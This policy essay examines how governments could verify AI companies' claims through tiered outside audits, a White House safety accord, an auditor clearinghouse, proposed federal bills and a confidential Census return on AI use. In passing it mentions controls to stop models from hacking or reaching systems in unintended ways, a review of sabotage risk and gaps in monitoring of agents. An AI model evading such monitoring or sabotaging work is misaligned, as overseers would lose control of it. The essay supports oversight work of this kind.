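Cross-checking takes less work, and officials could start now. They could compare a company's internal-use summary in California with its risk report in Brussels, its prospectus and its system card. A company that tells a safety regulator that AI barely speeds up its research, and tells investors that AI is transforming it, would have to explain the difference. But agencies need to share what they hold to make that comparison. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and employees' warnings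 to the legislature and the federal government, but not internal-use summaries. It also requires Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the summaries may contain the information that matters most to national security. An amendment letting Cal OES share them in confidence with a federal agency would create almost no extra work for companies, which have already written the summaries.

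## Outside auditors and who hires them

Suppose a company says it followed its own safety policy before releasing a model. To check this, an auditor would read the release checklist and the records of the decision, interview the staff who approved the release, and confirm that the model they approved is the one customers now use. The auditor would then give an opinion on the company's statement. Testing the model would not be enough, because a tester can show that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack but not whether the company followed its policy.

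Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may control its public product well while its staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. It may also give a model new tools the week after the auditor leaves. Computing records can reveal models that nobody mentioned. If a company can account for only 80% of its chip-hours, the auditor has to ask how it used the other 20%.

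### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit supports and how much the audit relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that it has no undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
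| Moderate | Months | Several systems and some of their internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, as they happen | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
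| Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

After a limited audit lasting three weeks, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a moderate audit, the auditor could also report having rerun the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Only an audit at the high level could rule out an undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The findings of an audit at the very high level should hold even if a well-resourced company is trying hard to cheat.

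These grades would help readers interpret work outsiders have already done. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first limited audits. METR went further this year when it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems, and the work did not include the planned check on computing power. That work would therefore probably fall between limited and moderate. A reader could not tell this from a statement that outside experts had reviewed the company.

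Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers undergo limited audits and that the leading developers soon undergo moderate ones. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic what it earns in minutes, so money is not the main obstacle for the largest companies.

The top two levels are not yet feasible. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that high assurance might be ready in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The hardest problem is proving that the auditor has missed nothing. Someone can easily switch off a safety filter or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor may find no trace. To rule out hidden models, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing, and methods for checking training runs are still being researched.

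The records auditors most need are often the ones companies most need to protect. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof may eventually help, because it lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it, but the calculations are still too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems.

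High assurance also has to be continuous, because an audit goes out of date when the model changes. Auditors could do some of this without new technology by working inside AI companies, as US regulators' inspectors do at the largest banks and nuclear plants.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. (The White House's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI.) The two-page accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

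1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or reaching systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

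The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

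On October 4 Trump announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

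The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for having any standards to audit against. An auditor hired before the standards exist might comment on drafts, but if it helps design the controls, it will later audit its own work. Companies also write their own standards, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by setting low ones.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company might argue that hiring a firm to test its models meets this commitment, even if the firm never examines its controls.

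Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from strict qualification rules. The accord also sets no assurance level, so a three-week test of one model and a year's work across the company could both count as audits. As Mascellino describes the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, and no layer requires the company to show the results to the government or the public. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could fill these gaps themselves.

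The government may have more power over the companies than the accord suggests. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception, like any other false marketing claim.

### What can go wrong when the audited company pays

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick one known for being lenient, and auditors who know this have a reason to be lenient. The company can also keep its riskiest systems out of the audit or prevent the auditor from publishing its findings.

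Financial auditing has a long record of conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Andersen could also end up auditing work it had helped design. After the scandal, Congress limited the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

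The board's inspections are broader evidence than one scandal, which cannot show how often payment distorts an auditor's judgement. Its inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking, even under the stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues also conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes that an audit guarantees there is none. Even an honest, independent AI auditor could therefore miss a lie, especially at the two lower levels of assurance.

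AI assessors depend on their clients in a way that financial auditors mostly don't. Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, but an AI developer can stop inviting assessors in. An assessor that wants access to the developer's next model therefore has a reason to soften its report on the current one. Outsiders sometimes can't check for conflicts of interest because they don't know who the assessors were. As of January, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors.

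The current arrangement also has advantages. A company that invites an assessor in is more likely to cooperate, and it can fix problems before release. METR's public criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports show that a company's chosen assessor can publish unwelcome findings, although outsiders can't see any criticism that an assessor left out. A narrow scope can also be useful if readers know what the assessors did not examine. For example, METR and Redwood Research examined only OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found gaps.

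### Rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules borrowed from finance. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the companies they audit, and staff who moved between a developer and an auditing firm would face a cooling-off period. Auditing firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on a single client.

The last rule is hard to follow in such a small industry. Financial auditors often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If an auditor earned equal fees from all six signatories of the accord and had no other clients, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor would need other clients, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

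Accreditation would let buyers know that an auditor has the necessary skills, and some state and federal bills would have governments license auditors. But a qualified auditor still has a reason to please whoever pays it. An overseer like the US accounting board could partly counter this incentive by inspecting audits, fining auditors and withdrawing their credentials. It could also give a second auditor the same access and check whether the two agreed. The board's experience suggests that an overseer would find many poor audits but not prevent them all.

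### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes taking the choice of auditor away from AI companies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms.

Suppose a developer wants an audit of a new model with strong hacking skills. Under such a scheme, the developer would pay into a common fund and request the audit from the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would find an accredited firm with the right expertise and no ties to the developer, and pay it from the fund. The developer could not punish the firm for an unfavorable report by hiring a rival next time, because the firm's future work would depend on the clearinghouse, which has more reason to care about accuracy than the developer does.

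The clearinghouse would largely solve the problems of selection and payment. By itself, it would not determine what the auditor may examine or who may publish the report, and the developer would still hold the data. It would therefore also need to set a minimum scope for each type of audit and require a public summary, because otherwise a neutral auditor could write a confidential report on the least risky part of the company.

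Voluntary fees make the scheme easier to start, but they also let the developers that most need an audit stay out. If six developers paid equal shares and one left, the fund would shrink by a sixth, so each developer would keep some influence over the clearinghouse. Customers, insurers or governments could reduce that influence by refusing to deal with developers that leave.

Randomly assigning auditors from a large pool would protect their independence well, but the pool is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluators, including those in government, employ only a few hundred full-time staff. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. If three firms could assess a model's biological risks and two had ties to its developer, the clearinghouse could assign only the third. Strict cooling-off rules would shrink the pool further. As a compromise,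 Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent company employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. They also suggest training academic researchers to increase the supply of auditors.

Political influence is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to ensure agencies can still oversee private auditors. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could also face political pressure. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, and they might give a clearinghouse the same order unless the law protected its right to publish.

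Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Regulators could run the fund, or large customers could contribute. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options would work for AI and did not recommend one. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but the accord's six signatories are due to hire their own auditors by then.

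### The interests of those who propose audits

Many of the people calling for audits would benefit from them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper. Desai notes that the AI Underwriting Company now offers an AI certification together with a US accountants' association. These interests are a good reason to be sceptical of claims about how much auditing the industry needs, but they do not make the problems with self-assessment less serious. Some of the proposals, such as limits on consulting, would also cost auditors money.

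AI assessment organisations generally get their money from philanthropy and AI companies. Donations may bias assessors because a donor who believes that AI is very dangerous may prefer alarming findings, just as a company may prefer reassuring ones. Auditors should therefore disclose their donors as well as their clients, and publish their criteria before they see any results.

Critics also worry about cost and false comfort. Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude small developers, which is a good argument for matching the level of assurance to the risk. False comfort is harder to avoid because AI audits still lack detailed, widely accepted criteria. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy even if the policy is weak, and customers may take this to mean the model is safe.

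### Auditing capability and usage figures

Most of these proposals cover only safety and security. Brundage and colleagues' framework covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, but it was not designed to assess broader economic effects. A company could pass such an audit while greatly exaggerating how many people use its products or how much of its code AI writes.

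Auditing a usage figure would probably be easier than auditing safety, because the company already has the records and the auditor does not have to predict what a model might do. To check a claim about weekly users, the auditor would get the company's definition in writing, recompute the total from the raw logs, and check a random sample of accounts for duplicates and automated use. This could settle whether OpenAI counted some people more than once in its EU figures for ChatGPT search. A financial auditor's opinion on a company's accounts does not normally cover usage figures.

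An audit of the claim that AI wrote 90% of a company's merged code changes could work in a similar way. The auditor might draw 400 changes at random and compare the company's label for each with the records of how staff made it. If 90% of them were AI-written, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But the auditor would first need a definition of "AI-written". Google's shares of 28.7% and 70.6% would both pass an audit, because both are correct. The auditor's opinion should therefore state what the figure leaves out, and perhaps also give the result under a standard definition.

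Audits of capability claims would be most useful for checking completeness. An auditor with access to the company's test logs could count every attempt and report whether the published score was typical or the best of 20. Brundage and colleagues expect moderate audits to detect this kind of cherry-picking in safety tests, and the same records would let auditors check benchmarks used in marketing.

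None of these audits would show whether using AI made anyone more productive. A company willing to falsify its logs could also deceive a limited or moderate audit. But companies probably exaggerate through convenient definitions and selective reporting much more often than they falsify logs, and these audits would be well suited to catching such exaggeration.

Governments could start with the AI they buy. Brundage and colleagues propose that public contracts require an audit at a stated level, by an accredited auditor, with the strictest rules in fields such as health and defence. The same requirement could cover any capability or usage figures a supplier used to win the contract. For example, an agency that chose a model for its coding score could ask the auditor to confirm the score and the number of attempts behind it.

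Contract conditions would not apply to developers that do not sell to the government, and an agency that badly wanted a product might waive them. The government's bargaining power is also uncertain. When OpenAI and Anthropic charged federal agencies $1 each, they had little direct revenue to lose by refusing an audit. But they presumably set that price to win government customers, and an agency could make an audit a condition of renewing the deal.

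## Public institutions that could do the checking

A government needs a public body with legal powers to check companies that do not want its contracts. The most important are the powers to obtain data, test models, enter a company and inspect its records, publish findings, and penalise false answers. The body needs to inspect records so that it can verify the data companies give it, and to publish its findings so that others do not have to take its word.

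### Four federal proposals

Four proposals in Congress would create such powers, but none is law. The oldest is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties among the draft's provisions. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reports that this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing, and that the sponsors tried to pass its parts separately.

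One part became the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

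*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest proposals. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table below describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, and relies on published summaries for the other three. A dash marks a power that those summaries do not mention.

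| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain data | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Developers need approval before release, so the regulator could insist on evidence | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Reporting duties |
| Test | Licensed private verifiers; the regulator can order repeat assessments | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators, before internal or public use | Verifiers licensed by CAISI |
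| Enter and inspect | Verifiers get access to records, staff and systems | — | Evaluators work inside the companies | — |
| Publish | Developers publish redacted assessments; the regulator gives Congress yearly incident totals | — | Developers must be more transparent | — |
| Penalise falsehood | Up to $1 million per violation per day | — | Civil penalties for violations | Civil penalties; attorneys general can sue |
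| Status | Introduced July 23; since revised | Announced December 3 | Not introduced | Never introduced |

The SAFE AI Act draft would do most to check claims about unreleased models, because government staff would test them before the company's own employees could use them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the earlier pace of gains on Epoch AI's index, the best models would improve by 21 points in that time, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The sponsors are still asking for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so the draft may change.

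A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million, but Transformer reports that a House rule capped the smaller bill at $20 million.

None of this legislation is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

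### Licensed verification bodies

Most of these proposals would rely on private verifiers that the government licenses. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what counts as safe enough, and competing expert organisations check whether a company's systems meet that standard. Fathom, which has spent two years developing and promoting this approach, distinguishes it from a compliance audit because verifiers examine the company's models with their own methods as well as reviewing its paperwork.

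The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require a licensed verifier for any developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that a developer's internal agents run without adequate monitoring. The regulator would receive the report at the same time as the company, which makes it harder for the company to get the findings softened first. By March 15 the company would have to tell the verifier how it will fix the problem, and the verifier would have a week to judge whether the plan is good enough. By March 31 the company would have to send the regulator its response and publish a redacted copy of the report.

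If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The regulator could also order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is the bill's best provision for checking claims, because no state law now in force gives officials a comparable way to find out whether a reassuring report was right.

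States have started more cautiously. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of licensed verification, and in May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot. Under Connecticut's scheme, the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check products against them, and companies that pass can tell customers so. A pilot could show what verification costs and whether two verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same product. It will provide little information about companies that stay out, which may have the most to hide. Fathom itself thinks participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic.

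### What the oil crisis taught

These bills mostly concern the risks of models. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers what a developer must put in its report on a new model, such as its risk assessments and intended uses. A company that exaggerated its number of business customers in an interview would not violate that ban. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which grew out of a similar distrust of companies' figures, is a better example to follow for checking adoption.

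When Arab producers cut off oil to the United States in October 1973, officials depended heavily on the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, for data on oil inventories and refinery output. Many Americans suspected that oil companies were holding back supplies to raise prices. The government had too few figures of its own to prove or disprove this suspicion.

Congress gave energy officials the power to demand company data in 1974, and the Department of Energy Organization Act created the Energy Information Administration (EIA) three years later. Under that law, the agency's head can collect and analyse data without the rest of the department's approval, and no other federal official has to approve the substance of the agency's statistical reports before publication. Companies must answer its main petroleum surveys or risk daily fines. The agency also took over from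 industry associations the job of estimating the country's proved oil and gas reserves.

This largely solved the problem of whose numbers to use. The American Petroleum Institute still publishes weekly figures on oil stocks, usually a day before the EIA does. Anyone can therefore compare the industry's voluntary survey with the government's mandatory one, but there is no equivalent pair of surveys for AI.

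The agency did not end suspicion of oil companies, which returns whenever petrol prices jump. Figures on stocks can show that supplies fell, but not why a company set a particular price. The checking was also vulnerable to budget cuts. After Congress reduced the agency's budget in 2011, the EIA stopped auditing the financial data that major oil and gas companies filed and suspended its report on their performance. AI use is harder to count than oil, because an "active user" can mean several things, whereas a barrel is always 42 gallons.

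### A confidential return on AI use

A government could require large AI providers to file a return with a statistics agency every quarter. In the United States the Census Bureau is the natural choice, because it runs the main business survey on AI and keeps a register of employers. It already collects a mandatory quarterly financial report from large corporations. Congress authorised that report and would probably have to authorise the new return too.

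| Field | What the provider would report | What it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | People who used the product in the past seven and 28 days, and how the company removed duplicates | Announced user totals |
| Business customers | Each customer's employer number, its seats and how many people used them | Adoption by industry and size of firm |
| Tokens by type of use | Separate totals for chat, coding agents, other agents and the API, plus prompts that people wrote | How intensively customers use AI |
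| Internal use | Tokens used by staff, and the share of research computing that AI agents directed | Claims about AI's role in building AI |

The Bureau would not need to see any conversations. Providers would not have to guess a customer's industry or size, because the Bureau could look these up in its register. If a provider did not know a small customer's employer number, the Bureau would match the customer by name and address, which would produce some errors. Cloud companies would also have to file, since many businesses reach Anthropic's models through them. Software sellers that bundle AI with other products would report the customers who used it, whether or not they paid for it separately.

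Census law lets the Bureau use such answers only for statistics, and protects them from subpoenas. The Bureau also has to make sure that nobody can work out one company's figures from a published total, which is difficult in an industry with so few large providers. Statisticians often use a rule like this one:

publish only if T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ p% of x₁

Here T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the two largest companies' figures, and p is a margin that the agency chooses. The rule protects the largest company from the second largest, which can subtract its own figure from the total. Suppose three providers supplied hospitals with 60, 36 and 4 trillion tokens in a quarter, for a total of 100 trillion. The second provider could subtract its 36 trillion and learn that the largest supplied at most 64 trillion, which is within 7% of the true figure. If p is 10, the remaining 4 trillion is less than the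 required 6 trillion (10% of 60 trillion), so the agency would not publish the hospital total. It could publish a total for all health care instead, provided that readers couldn't work out the hospital total by subtracting figures in other tables.

Counts of businesses are much safer to publish than counts of tokens, because readers can infer little about any one provider's share from a figure for AI use among hospitals. Internal use would be the hardest to publish, since only a handful of companies would report it, though the Bureau could perhaps give a broad range.

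### One figure from filing to publication

Suppose a provider tells investors that a million American businesses use its AI. The figures in this example are invented, except for the survey results and the number of employers.

| Step | Accounts or businesses left |
|---|---|
| The provider files its active business accounts | 1,000,000 |
| The Bureau checks the logs of 400 random accounts and finds 20 idle; the provider removes the idle accounts | 950,000 |
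| The Bureau merges accounts that belong to the same business | 800,000 |
| The Bureau removes self-employed people without staff | 450,000 |

The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so the provider reaches 7.5% of them. The number it claimed was close to its number of accounts but more than twice the number of employers it reaches.

Next, the Bureau compares the filing with its own survey. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects about 120,000 responses over 12 weeks, and about 9,000 of them should come from this provider's customers. If 6,300 of those customers say they use AI, the Bureau could call a few hundred of the other 2,700 to find out why they did not. It might find that the person who answered did not know what colleagues were doing, or that the provider had counted accounts that hardly anyone used. The calls would show how much of the gap between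 Ramp's payment data and the Census rate comes from respondents who don't know their firm uses AI.

The Bureau then combines every provider's list and removes the overlaps. If this leaves 1.8 million employers, or 30% of the total, and 70% of them report using AI, as in the first provider's case, they account for 21 of the survey's 25 percentage points. The other four points come from firms on no provider's list, perhaps because they use free tools or run a downloaded model. Adding those four points to the 30% on the lists gives an adoption rate of about 34%, a better estimate than either source could give alone. The Bureau could publish this rate with breakdowns by industry and size.

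The main weakness of a purely statistical return is that the provider's own figure of 450,000 would stay secret, so investors would still hear "a million". The Bureau could not pass the filing to the SEC, and the maximum fine under the census law for a wilfully false answer is $10,000, which is less than five seconds of Anthropic's recent revenue. Older energy laws let the EIA share some company data with other agencies, which helps enforcement but gives companies a reason to answer less candidly.

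A sensible compromise would be to publish each company's total active users and total business customers, using the Bureau's definitions, and keep the other fields confidential. Companies already announce these two numbers when they are flattering, so they would have a weak case for calling them trade secrets. Congress could also set a larger fine.

### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft equals about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and fees on the largest developers could cover it. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so small firms would be exempt. Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,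 which already have secure buildings and technical staff. That would save time, but the centres would have to take people off other defence work.

**Leaks** are a more serious worry, because a government file on how an unreleased model breaks into networks would be valuable to spies. The best protection is to collect less. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make its compliance auditor read sensitive records on site and forbid copying. But the bill would also make developers send the regulator an unredacted copy of every report they publish with redactions, which would create a collection of secrets for hackers to target. It would be safer for officials to read the full versions at the company. The statistical return would hold no model secrets, but a leaked customer list could still help a rival.

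**Capture by industry** could start before a law passes. According to Fathom, Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that by October the company was circulating a draft bill to lawmakers that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

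Verifiers could be captured too, since developers would still choose and pay them. To limit this risk, the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator revoke a licence, order a second assessment and require verifiers to disclose their funding. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, praises the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill's July text would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their accountability would depend on the regulator's willingness to revoke licences. The federally funded centres avoid much of the risk of capture because their agreements restrict outside work and they take no money from the developers they would assess.

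**Political control** is the objection with the most recent evidence, since officials told CAISI to stop publishing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the new regulator, which offers little protection. Its better safeguard is to require developers to publish assessments, so the regulator could not suppress one by staying silent. State attorneys general could also ask for copies. Congress could give a statistics agency the same freedom the EIA has to publish without approval, but that would do less to protect the agency's head than its release dates. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

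Obsolete definitions are already a problem. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. If training methods keep improving, models that need less computation could become dangerous and still fall outside the law. Congress could fix this by letting the regulator lower the threshold too. Keeping the tests up to date is harder, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. The best solution is to let the agency write the definitions, review them every year and run the old and new versions side by side for a few quarters. Without that overlap, a new definition breaks the data series, as happened when the Census Bureau changed its AI question.

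**Companies abroad** would be mostly beyond an inspector's reach. A US law can bind a Chinese developer that sells to Americans, but American officials could not inspect its offices in Hangzhou. They could still test any model it offers for download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. American cloud companies could report how many tokens their customers use on foreign models, which would cover much of the commercial use. Nobody would report the use of a model that a business downloads and runs on its own machines, so the Census Bureau would have to ask the business.
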